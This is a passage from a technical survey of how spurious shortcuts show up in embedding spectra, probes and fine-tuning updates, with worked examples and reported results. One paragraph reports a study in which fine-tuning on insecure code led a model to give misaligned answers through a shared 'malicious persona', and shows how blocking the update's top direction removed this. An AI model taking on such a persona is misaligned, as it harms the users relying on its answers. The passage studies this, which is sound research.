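The capitals had the largest effect. When the share of training reviews with the shortcut rose from 0% to 99%, Llama's accuracy on clean reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, about the level of guessing. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Most of Llama's loss came as the share rose from 95% to 99%. The gap between its accuracy on reviews with the shortcut and on clean reviews was 14.4 points at a share of 90%, 17.8 at 95% and about 51 at 99%.

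In separate runs with 10,000 training examples and a 99% ratio, Singh tested a penalty that pushes the two directions apart. The table gives accuracy on data where the shortcut is absent or uncorrelated with the label. The gap is how much better the model does when the shortcut always matches the label.

| Shortcut | Model | Accuracy | Gap | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 30.2 points | 79.6% |
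| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 37.4 points | 71.2% |
| Shared words | Llama | 80.2% | 15.0 points | 90.2% |
| Shared words | Gemma | 81.3% | 13.0 points | 91.3% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 14.0 points | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 11.5 points | 88.0% |

Before the penalty, the final CDRE for capitals was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. For the speaker prefix it was below 0.01 in both, so the prefix and task directions were already nearly perpendicular and the penalty could change little. A probe could still decode the prefix almost perfectly. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task's, and that being decodable is not enough to make it harmful.

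The speaker-prefix results fit this conclusion only partly. The prefix gaps in the table are nearly as large as those for shared words, and Llama's prefix gap was about 30 points in the earlier runs. A plot in the appendix shows CDRE values of roughly 0.09 to 0.15 for the prefix in Llama's deep layers, close to those for shared words. A low CDRE therefore did not mean that the model ignored the shortcut. The four gains from the penalty are also all exactly 10.0 points, which is unusual for separate training runs and makes replication important.

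The two-feature model shows how a model can rely on a shortcut even when its CDRE is zero. On a balanced sample, the bird probe uses only the first number and the background probe only the second, so the two directions are perpendicular and CDRE is 0. But the head with weights of 0.725 for the bird and 0.225 for the background still relies on the background. A high CDRE indicates a different problem. If the network adds bird and background into a single number, both probes have to use it and CDRE is 1.

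CDRE also depends on the sample used to train the probes. If we train both probes with a ridge penalty of 0.1 on the 95% sample, the bird probe has weights of 0.725 and 0.225, and the background probe has the same weights in reverse. CDRE is then 0.57, compared with 0 on the balanced sample, although the encoder is the same. Singh's balanced probe sets avoid this problem, but with only 100 reviews the probes may be noisy. Two random vectors with the same covariance as the embeddings have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{P}$, or 0.14 for a participation ratio of 50. A value of that size is hard to interpret without comparing it to the value for probes trained on shuffled labels.

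### Centroids of classes and backgrounds

The squared-cosine index that Deng and colleagues use in BiasFlow compares averages instead of probes. Its full name is the Inter-class Bias-alignment Metric Index, or IBMI. For any number of classes, the definition is

$$\text{IBMI} = \frac{\text{variance of } \mu_k \cdot w \text{ over the classes } k}{\lambda_{\max}(S_B)},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average embedding of class $k$ and $w$ is the direction from the centroid of one background to that of the other, scaled to length 1. $S_B$ is the covariance matrix of the class averages, so its largest eigenvalue is the most variance the averages have in any direction. (Deng and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

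An encoder that ignores the background still has an IBMI of 1 because of class composition, even if the bias is slight. Let $m_W$ and $m_L$ be its average embeddings of waterbirds and landbirds. At a bias ratio of 95%, the average image on water is $0.95m_W + 0.05m_L$ and the average image on land is $0.05m_W + 0.95m_L$. The difference is

$$0.9\,(m_W - m_L),$$

which points exactly along the line between the classes. Scaling the direction to length 1 removes the factor 0.9, so IBMI is 1. At a bias ratio of 51% the factor would be only 0.02, but IBMI would still be 1. At exactly 50% the difference is zero and the index is undefined.

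The within-class version, W-IBMI, avoids this problem by comparing backgrounds separately for each class:

$$\text{W-IBMI} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\|\mu_{k,\text{water}} - \mu_{k,\text{land}}\|^2}{d}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The next table shows the measures for three encoders in the two-feature model, computed on a sample with a bias ratio of 95%.

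| Encoder | Correlation of top axis with background, all images | Same, within a class | IBMI | W-IBMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both intact ($a = b = 1$) | 0.97 | 1 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Core weakened ($a = 0.2$, $b = 1$) | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 |

Only the two within-class measures separate the bird-only encoder from the other two encoders. Neither measure distinguishes the intact encoder from the one with the weakened core, because both encode the background equally strongly. Since these measures capture how strongly the background is encoded, an evaluator would need another test for reliance on it.

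W-IBMI also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If every number in the embeddings doubles, W-IBMI quadruples, even though halving each weight in the head would keep the predictions the same. Deng and colleagues therefore do not use it to rank architectures. A value of zero does not prove that the embeddings no longer encode the background, because two groups can have the same average and still differ in spread.

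In their experiments on the celebrity faces, the two indices moved in opposite directions. They added a penalty that pulls together the averages for men and women within each class. W-IBMI, which the penalty directly targets, fell as expected from 0.090 to 0.001, while IBMI rose towards 1. With the differences within each class nearly gone, only class composition still separated the averages for men and women. An evaluator who used IBMI as a measure of bias would have concluded that the penalty made the embeddings worse.

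IBMI did not follow worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds either. An ordinarily trained network had an IBMI of 0.357 and a worst-group accuracy of 79.0%. Training to minimise the worst group's loss lowered IBMI only slightly, to 0.329, but raised worst-group accuracy to 88.8%. *Just Train Twice* lowered IBMI to 0.060 but raised worst-group accuracy only to 80.8%.

### Naming a shortcut from the classifier's weights

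All the measures that use attribute labels require somebody to suspect the cue first. BEE (*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*; Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) instead produces a list of candidate cues in words. It starts from a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same embedding space, so one can compare the weights of a linear classifier with the embedding of a word.

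BEE trains a linear layer on the frozen embeddings. The weights for each class start as the embedding of the class name, so the initial classifier measures how similar an image is to the word "waterbird" or "landbird". During training, the weights shift towards whatever helps predict the labels. If most waterbirds appear on water, the "waterbird" weights move towards the embedding of "water". A bit-ml blog post on the method describes the final weights as a summary of what counts as evidence for a class.

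To find candidate cues, Păduraru and colleagues have one model write captions for the training images and extract key phrases from them. A language model and a dictionary database then remove phrases that refer to the classes themselves. Each remaining concept $c$, with embedding $v_c$, gets a score for each class $k$:

$$s_{k,c} = w_k \cdot v_c - \min_{j} w_j \cdot v_c.$$

The score is high if the concept is much more similar to this class's weights than to those of the least similar class. BEE ranks the concepts by score and cuts the list where the curve of scores bends most sharply.

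In the two-feature model, let the initial weights be (1, 0) for waterbirds and (−1, 0) for landbirds, and let the word "water" have the embedding (0, 1). Before training, the score of "water" is 0. Suppose training moves the waterbird weights to (0.725, 0.225) and the landbird weights to (−0.725, −0.225). BEE scales the weights to length 1, which makes the waterbird weights (0.955, 0.296). The score of "water" is then 0.296 − (−0.296), or about 0.59.

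The disadvantage of subtracting the minimum is that, with many classes, "firefighter" could score highly for both "fire truck" and "ambulance" as long as it is dissimilar to some third class. The blog post's formula instead subtracts the highest similarity to any other class, which favours concepts specific to one class. With two classes, both formulas rank the positively associated concepts in the same order.

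BEE does not need bias-conflicting examples, so it can work where the within-class spectrum contains no trace of the background. Păduraru and colleagues tested this by removing all the bias-conflicting images from the Waterbirds training data. An ordinary linear classifier then reached 43.2% worst-group accuracy. When they penalised class weights for differing in their similarity to the concepts BEE had found, this rose to 57.9%. The same penalty with random concepts unrelated to the classes gave 46.6%, so most of the gain came from the choice of concepts. On the celebrity faces, the gain was less than one point.

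On ImageNet, BEE linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". CLIP's accuracy was 100% for a peafowl alone but 5.3% on generated images of a peafowl with firemen, 93.4% of which it labelled "fire truck". A cluttered scene could explain some of the lost accuracy, but hardly so many identical wrong answers. In medical notes, BEE found that the phrase "chest examination" counted as evidence for "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note had a much smaller effect. Among notes with a finding, the share that the classifier recognised fell by 2.2%.

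A high score may partly reflect a similarity between "waterbird" and "water" that CLIP had before training, because the score uses the final weights rather than the drift. Păduraru and colleagues suspect that most of the shortcuts they found come from the training dataset, because the same concepts misled ImageNet networks trained independently of CLIP. They do not claim to separate the dataset's contribution from CLIP's.

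BEE can only find cues named in its list of concepts. The captioning model might describe a chest X-ray without mentioning the metal token in the corner, and BEE would then never test it. Projecting the images onto an eigenvector doesn't require naming the cue first, so an evaluator who compares the images with the highest and lowest projections might still notice that one group has the token.

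## Shortcuts that leave the spectrum unchanged

The eigenvalues can be identical for a model that relies on a shortcut and one that does not. To find out what a dominant direction encodes, an evaluator therefore also has to use labels, captions or the head's weights, or at least look at the images.

### What the eigenvalues leave out

A standard matrix decomposition writes the centred embeddings as

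$$X = U \Sigma V^\top.$$

The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which determine the eigenvalues. The columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors, and each row of $U$ gives one image's position along them, on a scale that makes all directions equally wide. Apart from a constant, a linear head with weights $w$ produces the outputs

$$Xw = U \Sigma V^\top w.$$

These outputs follow the bird or the background depending on how heavily the head weights each direction, given by $V^\top w$, and which images lie at each end of it, given by $U$. Effective rank, the participation ratio and the other summary numbers depend only on $\Sigma$. If two models have the same $\Sigma$, these numbers and any other function of the eigenvalues will be the same for both.

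The calculation also doesn't use the labels, so even assigning them at random would leave an independent encoder's spectrum unchanged. If the task for the 2,000 bird images changed from naming the bird to naming the habitat, the shortcut and the core feature would swap roles, but the spectrum would stay the same.

This argument shows only that equal spectra are possible. Among networks that share an architecture and a training method, rank may still fall as reliance on the shortcut rises, as it did in Park and colleagues' experiments. The argument also doesn't cover measures that use labels or the head, such as spectra within a class or the angle between two probes.

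### One encoder, two heads

In the two-feature model with bird and background components of size 1, a head with weights (1, 0) classifies every bird in a balanced sample correctly, while a head with weights (0, 1) misclassifies every bias-conflicting image. The participation ratio on this sample is 2 with either head because the embeddings are the same.

Kirichenko and colleagues' method for retraining the last layer, *deep feature reweighting*, produces such pairs in practice. They train the new head on a balanced subset of the validation data, which contains every image from the smallest group and the same number from each other group. Because this subset is small compared with the number of features, they add a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and they average the heads from ten random balanced subsets.

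The table shows the results for two image and two text datasets. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Task and shortcut | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, background (Waterbirds) | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour, gender (celebrity faces) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
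| Relation between two sentences, negation words (MultiNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comment, mention of an identity group (CivilComments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

In every row, both heads have the same spectrum, but the new head has lower average accuracy. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore prefer the old head.

A classifier can learn a shortcut even if its encoder was never trained on the biased data. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A linear head trained on the usual Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%, while heads trained on equally many images with balanced backgrounds averaged 82.9%. Because the encoder was frozen, any given set of images has the same spectrum whichever head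 is used, so the spectrum contains no information about what either head learned. Darbinyan and colleagues also report that, on the same embeddings, heads trained with stochastic gradient descent can differ drastically from the L-BFGS heads they used, and that some have higher worst-group accuracy.

In the opposite case, the head is robust but the encoder would also support a biased one. Deng and colleagues found this with GroupDRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method for minimising the loss on the worst group. On the frozen encoder, they trained a new head on biased data, another on balanced validation data, and a linear probe for gender. The table compares three ways of training a ResNet-18 on the celebrity faces: ordinary training, GroupDRO, and GroupDRO plus their penalty on differences between men and women within each class.

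| Training of the encoder | Worst group, own head | Worst group, new biased head | Worst group, new balanced head | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 93.2% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 81.3% | 92.5% |
| GroupDRO with penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 84.4% | 72.2% |

The three heads in each row use the same encoder, so they share one spectrum. In the GroupDRO row, their worst-group accuracy still ranges from 40.7% to 86.3%. The penalty made the encoder itself more resistant, but the probe could still recover gender fairly often.

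Deng and colleagues trained the two new heads on data with different group balances, but they also fitted the biased head by stochastic gradient descent and the balanced one with L-BFGS, so they don't attribute the whole difference to the group mix. With three training runs per figure, a two-point gap between the balanced heads means little, but a 40-point gap between the two new heads is hard to attribute to chance.

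Researchers disagree about how often the fault lies in the head. *HSFM* (2026), which edits embeddings to train a better head, starts from the premise that poor worst-group performance doesn't necessarily mean the embeddings are poor. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that debiasing methods rest on tenuous assumptions, including that a network learns both features and only weights them badly in the last layer.

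Kirichenko and colleagues tested the limits of their method on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was one of two other digits in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. When the top half matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions. A new head trained on the frozen embeddings could still recover the digits and the clothes with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks. When the top half matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the new head recovered all three well.

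They trained a new head for this test because covering the top half with black would have been inconclusive. A black patch has few white pixels, like a handwritten 1, so the network might still have used it as a cue. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) similarly argues that if a network fails when its inputs are masked after training, the embeddings may still contain the information, and another head could recover it.

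In an experiment on shape and texture, retraining the head also achieved only part of the change that training the whole network did. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape in 21.4% of images whose shape and texture suggested different objects. Training a new head on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Some of the bias toward texture therefore seems to be in the embeddings, where a spectrum might in principle reflect it.

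### Exchanged roles

Two different encoders can also have the same spectrum. Suppose one encoder has a bird component of size 1 and a background component of size 0.2, and another has these sizes swapped. The formula for the eigenvalues in the two-feature model is symmetric in the two sizes, so the spectra are identical at every bias ratio.

The consequences for the birds are very different. As an example, we can add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each component and train the best possible classifier on data with a bias ratio of 95%.

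| | Bird 1, background 0.2 | Bird 0.2, background 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues on a balanced sample, with noise | 1.04, 0.08 | 1.04, 0.08 |
| Participation ratio | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy on the biased data | about 100% | 96% |
| Accuracy on bias-conflicting images | about 100% | 32% |

The second encoder gives the classifier clear information about the background but little about the bird. If an image contains water, the odds of a waterbird are 19 to 1 before the bird component is considered. To overturn these odds, the bird component has to be below about −0.29. For landbirds it averages −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so it falls that low only 32% of the time. The classifier's decisions are reasonable given the data it has, and the errors arise because the encoder makes the background component larger than the bird component.

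Principal components with large eigenvalues can capture a shortcut feature, such as colour in a digit-recognition dataset. Li and colleagues built a two-class dataset in which digits 0–4 were red 90% of the time and digits 5–9 were green 90% of the time. Without using a trained network, they projected the raw images onto the two leading principal components, which largely preserved the colour. They had to know that the task was to recognise digits to interpret this as a shortcut.

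Computing a spectrum for each class distinguishes the two encoders in the example. At a bias ratio of 95%, the background contributes a variance of 0.19 among waterbirds in the encoder with the large background component and 0.0076 in the other. But if posture or lighting varied as much as the background, the within-class spectrum would be ambiguous too.

### Cues with little variance

A shortcut can also lie along a direction that hardly counts in the spectrum. Suppose an embedding varies along 99 directions with a variance of 1 each, and training adds one more direction with a variance of 0.01. The total variance becomes 99.01. The new direction's share is about 0.0001, and the summaries barely move:

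| Summary | 99 directions | With the cue added |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 99 | 99.06 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 99 | 99.33 |
| Participation ratio | 99 | 99.02 |

The cue slightly raises the effective rank, when a shortcut would be expected to lower it. The increase would also be hard to notice, because with 2,000 images and normally distributed embeddings, leaving out 100 images would shift the estimated effective rank by about 0.13 on average, twice as much as the cue does.

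The head can make up for the cue's small variance with a large weight. Suppose the cue takes the values +0.1 and −0.1, and the bird takes the values +1 and −1 along another direction. A head with a weight of 1 for the bird and 50 for the cue adds ±1 for the bird and ±5 for the cue, so the cue determines every prediction.

Ordinary training does make such a head less likely. When only the head is trained, it fits a direction with variance 0.01 a hundred times more slowly than one with variance 1. If the directions are uncorrelated, a ridge penalty of 0.1 would leave the small direction with 9% of its unpenalised weight and the large one with 91%. But with a penalty of 0.001, the small direction also keeps 91%. And if a developer rescales all the directions to equal variance before fitting the head, the disadvantage disappears. So, other things being equal, a cue with little variance is less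 likely to be a shortcut than one with a lot, but the spectrum can't rule it out.

An experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that reducing the variance along a cue's direction is a poor way to reduce reliance on the cue. They added a training penalty on the share of total variance along the line between the average embeddings of men and women. On the celebrity faces, this changed worst-group accuracy from 38.3% to 39.5% for an ordinarily trained network, and from 75.7% to 0.6% for *Just Train Twice*. The penalty that acts within each class raised the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 38.3% to 61.1%.

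The result is awkward because, on biased data, the line between men and women also reflects hair colour. Deng and colleagues think the variance penalty removed information about the task, which would explain why it harmed the robust methods. The comparison also used only one training run per setting. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a cue with less variance does less harm.

### Rare cues

A cue may contribute little variance because few images contain it. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) reports that networks learned spurious cues from very few images. It also mentions an earlier case in which a training set contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The trained classifier then gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher likelihood for any image with a pink background.

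They ran their experiments on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 to 60,000 training images each. They picked a target class and added a fixed pattern to a few of its training images, such as a small square in the corner or faint random noise across the whole image. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and measured the share for which the predicted probability of the target class rose by more than 0.1. They call this share the *spurious score*, and it directly measures the model's reliance on the pattern.

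For the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly as the number of altered training images increased from zero to three, on all three datasets and for both plotted target classes. Sometimes a single altered image was enough. Patterns spread over the whole picture were generally easier to learn than small ones in a corner.

Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% for all the models, whether the training set contained no altered images or 1,000. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from the other classes, accuracy began to fall further once the training set contained around 10 to 100 altered images.

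They also tested natural cues, using photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn or water. They removed one context from the training data, put back a few images of one kind of object in that context, and counted how often the network gave that object's label to other objects in the same context. Ten images out of more than 50,000 had a significant effect in five of nine trials. Networks can thus learn natural cues from a handful of examples, but less reliably than artificial ones.

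The spectrum has almost no chance of showing this. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the images contains a cue that shifts the embedding by a distance $\Delta$, the cue adds a variance of

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2.$$

Suppose the other directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the cue shifts the embedding by 10, a very large amount. If 3 of 60,000 images contain the cue, it adds a variance of 0.005, half as much as the cue in the previous example. If no image in the evaluation data contains the cue, it adds no variance.

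Searching for outliers within the class is more promising but still difficult. With three altered images among 6,000 of the same class, the proof by Tran and colleagues guarantees success only if the altered images lie about 110 standard deviations from the rest. The test may work at smaller distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The test also needs the training data, because the altered images are there.

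Yang and colleagues explain the sudden onset with a linear regression in which a cue appears in a small share of one class. If the cue is strong compared with the noise in its direction, the model's use of it jumps as soon as that share exceeds zero. In their experiments, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random noise added to the training images both reduced reliance on the cue with little loss of accuracy, but neither eliminated it. This agrees with the calculation for the low-variance cue, where a penalty also weakened the low-variance direction most.

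### Cues that act only in combination

The covariance matrix shows only how pairs of numbers vary together, so a cue made up of three-way relations can leave it unchanged. Suppose photographers took the bird pictures with two cameras over two seasons. At the lake, they mostly used camera A in summer and camera B in winter. In the forest, they did the reverse. Waterbirds and landbirds were equally common in the pictures from each camera and in those from each season. Neither camera nor season alone predicts the bird, but together they predict the label correctly for 95% of the images.

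Write the bird as $y$, the camera as $u$ and the season as $v$, each with the values +1 and −1. The label then usually equals the product $uv$. Suppose an encoder records the three features as three numbers. Every pair is uncorrelated:

$$E[yu] = E[yv] = E[uv] = 0, \qquad \text{but} \qquad E[yuv] = 0.9.$$

The eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1, and the participation ratio is 3. In a sample where camera and season are unrelated to the bird, $E[yuv]$ is 0, but the eigenvalues and the participation ratio are the same. Linear probes would not help either, since no weighted sum of camera and season predicts the label.

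A linear head cannot use this cue, but a small network on top of the embedding can, because $uv = |u + v| - 1$ and two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value. The danger is therefore greatest if the evaluator takes the embeddings from a layer several layers before the output. If a later layer computes the product and stores it as a separate number, that number has a correlation of 0.9 with the bird, and the spectrum at that layer changes in the usual way.

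This is a constructed example, and there is reason to think such shortcuts are less common than simple ones. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory, the network learns a single-input cue before a core feature that combines inputs in this way. The network would also be slow to learn a combined cue, but it might still learn that cue first if the core feature is even harder.

### Shortcuts in the tail of fine-tuning updates

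A study of language models found a similar gap between spectrum and behaviour in the models' weights. In Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, the matrix under study is not a table of embeddings but the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

They decompose this update for each weight matrix, keep only the components with the largest singular values, and add the result back to the base model without further training.

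The experiments covered three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four tasks. One task was to detect toxic comments, where the shortcut is the mention of certain groups of people. The other three were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether evidence supports a claim. In these three, the shortcut is overlap in wording. The *group gap* is the difference in accuracy between the majority and minority groups. In all 12 combinations of model and task, truncation reduced the gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Keeping between 5% and 20% of the components gave the best results.

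The singular values did not reveal the shortcut. For any one model they were nearly the same on every dataset, including an extreme control in which a marker appeared in every negative film review of the training set and in no positive one. The small Qwen model fine-tuned on these reviews was at chance on balanced data, with an accuracy of about 51% and a gap of about 83 points, but its update had the usual spectrum. The energy (the sum of the squared singular values) was not concentrated in a few components, since it took 73% to 78% of them to account for 90% of it.

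Sun and Troitskii propose that fine-tuning stores the broad patterns of the task in the large components and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, in the small ones. Their controls support the idea that the components' order by size matters. When they kept the smallest components instead, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank, and keeping random components gave results in between.

But the base model is less biased, and any truncation moves the weights back towards it. The researchers acknowledge that this may account for some of the improvement, and they leave the mechanism as a hypothesis. The truncation needs no group labels, but they report the best setting for each combination, which they could identify only by using those labels to measure the gap.

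A shortcut in the tail of the spectrum seems to contradict the theory of Lim and colleagues, which places shortcuts in the leading modes. Darbinyan and colleagues' results on frozen embeddings are consistent with that theory. When they kept only the 20 leading principal components, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.2% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. They note that these components usually contain spurious features.

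In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut in the top singular direction of a fine-tuning update. They used LoRA, a method that trains only a low-rank addition to each weight matrix. In one experiment they fine-tuned a coding model on insecure code, which is known to make models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They attribute this to a malicious persona that all the training examples share. When they repeated the fine-tuning and blocked changes along the first update's top singular direction, the share of misaligned answers fell from 4.0% to zero, and the model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% before. The first singular value was clearly larger than the second in all three of their experiments.

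Their theorem helps to explain when to expect this. Let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the top singular vectors of the update, and $u_S$ and $v_S$ the directions through which the shortcut acts. Then

$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2m}{s\sqrt{r}} - \text{noise},$$

where $s$ is the average strength with which the training examples push the model towards the shortcut, $m$ is the strength of their common push towards the task, and $r$ is the number of directions over which the task is spread. The noise term shrinks as the dataset grows. If the shortcut's push is ten times the task's and the task occupies 16 directions, the overlap is at least 0.95. If the pushes are equal and the task occupies four directions, the bound is zero and the theorem says nothing.

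A persona that runs through every training example can plausibly meet the condition, but word overlap or the mention of a religion may well not, because it only tends to occur with a particular label. The training method also differs, since Sun and Troitskii trained all the weights. When they tried LoRA on the toxic comments, no rank matched both the accuracy of full fine-tuning and the smaller gap of the truncated models.

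The two accounts also rank directions by different quantities. An eigenvalue of the embeddings measures how much the inputs vary along a direction, while a singular value of the update measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to it. The effect on the layer's output depends on the singular value multiplied by the standard deviation of the inputs along that direction. A component with a singular value of 10 changes the output by about 1 if its inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, while one with a singular value of 0.5 changes it by about 5 if its inputs have a standard deviation of 10. The second component ranks far lower in the update, but its input direction ranks at the top in the embeddings.

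A base model that already represents word overlap strongly might therefore need only a small change in its weights to rely on it. The shortcut would occupy both a leading direction of the embeddings and the tail of the weight update. It is unknown whether this happened in the 12 combinations, because Sun and Troitskii inferred the shortcut's location from the effect of truncation. They name direct probing of the large and small components as the most important next step.

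## Other causes of a low or changing rank

An evaluator can also suspect a shortcut where there is none. Effective rank depends on the number of classes, the number and variety of the examples, and the training settings, and any of these can change it even when the data contains no shortcut.

### Class structure

Training a classifier pulls together the embeddings of images that share a label. If training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly, each class can shrink almost to a single point, with the class averages at equal distances from one another. Researchers call this *neural collapse*. With K equally common classes, the centred class averages add up to zero, so they span at most K − 1 directions. A fully collapsed network has K − 1 equal nonzero eigenvalues, so its effective rank is 9 with ten classes and 1 with two. *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector*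 (2026) gives a similar bound for models of tabular data, where the rank of the representations is at most the number of classes.

A bird classifier has two classes, so we should expect a rank near 1 after long training, whichever feature it uses. Suppose the two invented models from the first section have both collapsed, so that every test image sits at +1 or −1 according to the model's answer. Both spectra then have a single direction. Computing a separate spectrum for each class hardly helps. Among the 1,000 waterbirds, the variance is 0.19 for the background-only model, which misclassifies 50 of them, and 0.23 for the bird-only model, which misclassifies 60. The models differ in which waterbirds they misclassify, since all 50 of the background-only model's errors are on land, while 57 of the bird-only model's 60 are on water.

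Even incomplete collapse can greatly lower the rank. For example, if the difference between two classes in a 2,048-dimensional embedding has a variance of 1, and every direction also has a within-class variance of 0.001, the participation ratio is 9.3 and the effective rank is 315. If further training reduces the within-class variance to 0.0001, the participation ratio falls to 1.5 and the effective rank to 5.8. An evaluator comparing the two checkpoints might mistake these drops for growing reliance on a shortcut.

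Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, measured how much of a spectrum separates the classes. They embedded the ten classes of CIFAR-10 using three image networks pretrained on ImageNet, without further training. The first 9 to 11 principal directions held 90% of the variation between class averages, close to the nine directions that ten averages can span. By contrast, 90% of the total variance was spread over 191 to 443 directions. Between 27% and 41% of the variance lay beyond the first 60 directions, where the class averages barely differed. A network that collapsed onto these ten classes would lose that variance, and the rank of its embeddings would fall towards nine.

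An evaluator can control for class structure by comparing only networks with the same classes and similar training lengths. Subtracting each class's average embedding before computing the spectrum removes the K − 1 directions between the averages, but a strong shortcut also contributes little variance within a class.

### Sample size and noise

A small sample lowers the measured rank even when that rank is far below its limit of n − 1 for n examples. Suppose an embedding has 512 uncorrelated numbers, each with a true variance of 1. The true covariance matrix then has 512 equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 512. In a finite sample, some directions vary more than others by chance, so the measured eigenvalues spread out and the participation ratio falls below 512.

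The *Marchenko–Pastur law* describes this spread for large random matrices. With d dimensions and n examples, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the range

$$\Big(1-\sqrt{d/n}\Big)^2 \le \lambda \le \Big(1+\sqrt{d/n}\Big)^2.$$

For 512 dimensions and 2,048 examples, d/n is 0.25, and the eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25. The largest is nine times the smallest, although all the true variances are equal. The average eigenvalue is still 1, but the average squared eigenvalue is 1 + d/n, or 1.25. The participation ratio is therefore

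$$\frac{d^2}{d\,(1+d/n)} = \frac{512}{1.25} \approx 410.$$

The next table gives the results for other sample sizes.

| Examples | Range of nonzero eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 to 9 | 102 | 113 |
| 512 | 0 to 4 | 256 | 311 |
| 2,048 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 410 | 452 |
| 8,192 | 0.56 to 1.56 | 482 | 496 |

The law also provides a baseline for noise. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) uses the distance between the spectrum of a model's activations and the Marchenko–Pastur baseline as one of several signals for detecting hallucinations and unfamiliar inputs. In the example above, an eigenvalue well above 2.25 would be hard to explain by chance, but it could represent the class, the lighting or any other real difference between the images.

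Real embeddings do not have equal variances. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation that covers more general cases:

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{\text{true}},$$

where "measured" and "true" are participation ratios, and m is the number of recorded neurons. The term 1/m applies when these neurons are a sample from a larger population, as in a brain recording. An evaluator who has the whole layer of a network can drop it. The approximation assumes that the embeddings have similar lengths and that all the quantities are large.

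The bias matters most when groups differ in size. If the true participation ratio is 50 for every group, the estimate would be about 47.5 for the 950 waterbirds on water in the invented test set and about 25 for the 50 waterbirds on land. The small group's embeddings would seem to occupy about half as many directions only because the group is small.

The easiest control is to draw the same number of examples from each group or dataset. Recomputing the participation ratio on half of the sample shows whether the sample is large enough. With 1,024 examples instead of 2,048, the value in the first example would fall from 410 to 341, so 2,048 is still too few. Chun and colleagues also offer a corrected estimator. They write the participation ratio as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are averages of products of activations. The bias comes from products that repeat an example or neuron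 where the formula calls for different ones, so the estimator leaves those products out. One version corrects only for the sampling of inputs, which is appropriate when every neuron in the layer is observed.

Measurement noise, by contrast, raises the measured rank and could hide a real fall if left uncorrected. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each row of the matrix is a token's vector averaged over many contexts, and the error in this average adds roughly the same variance to every direction. Suppose only ten of 512 directions carry real variance, with a value of 1 each, and the noise adds 0.01 to all 512. The participation ratio rises from 10 to 22. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so a single correction would not have worked for all of them. Splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the covariance between them cancels the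 noise on average, provided the noise is independent in the two halves.

### Narrow and repetitive evaluation sets

Embeddings have a low rank when the examples differ in few ways, even if the model could distinguish many other differences. If all the bird pictures showed gulls in flight, bill shape and posture would vary little and so contribute little variance to the embeddings, whether or not the network had learned to represent them.

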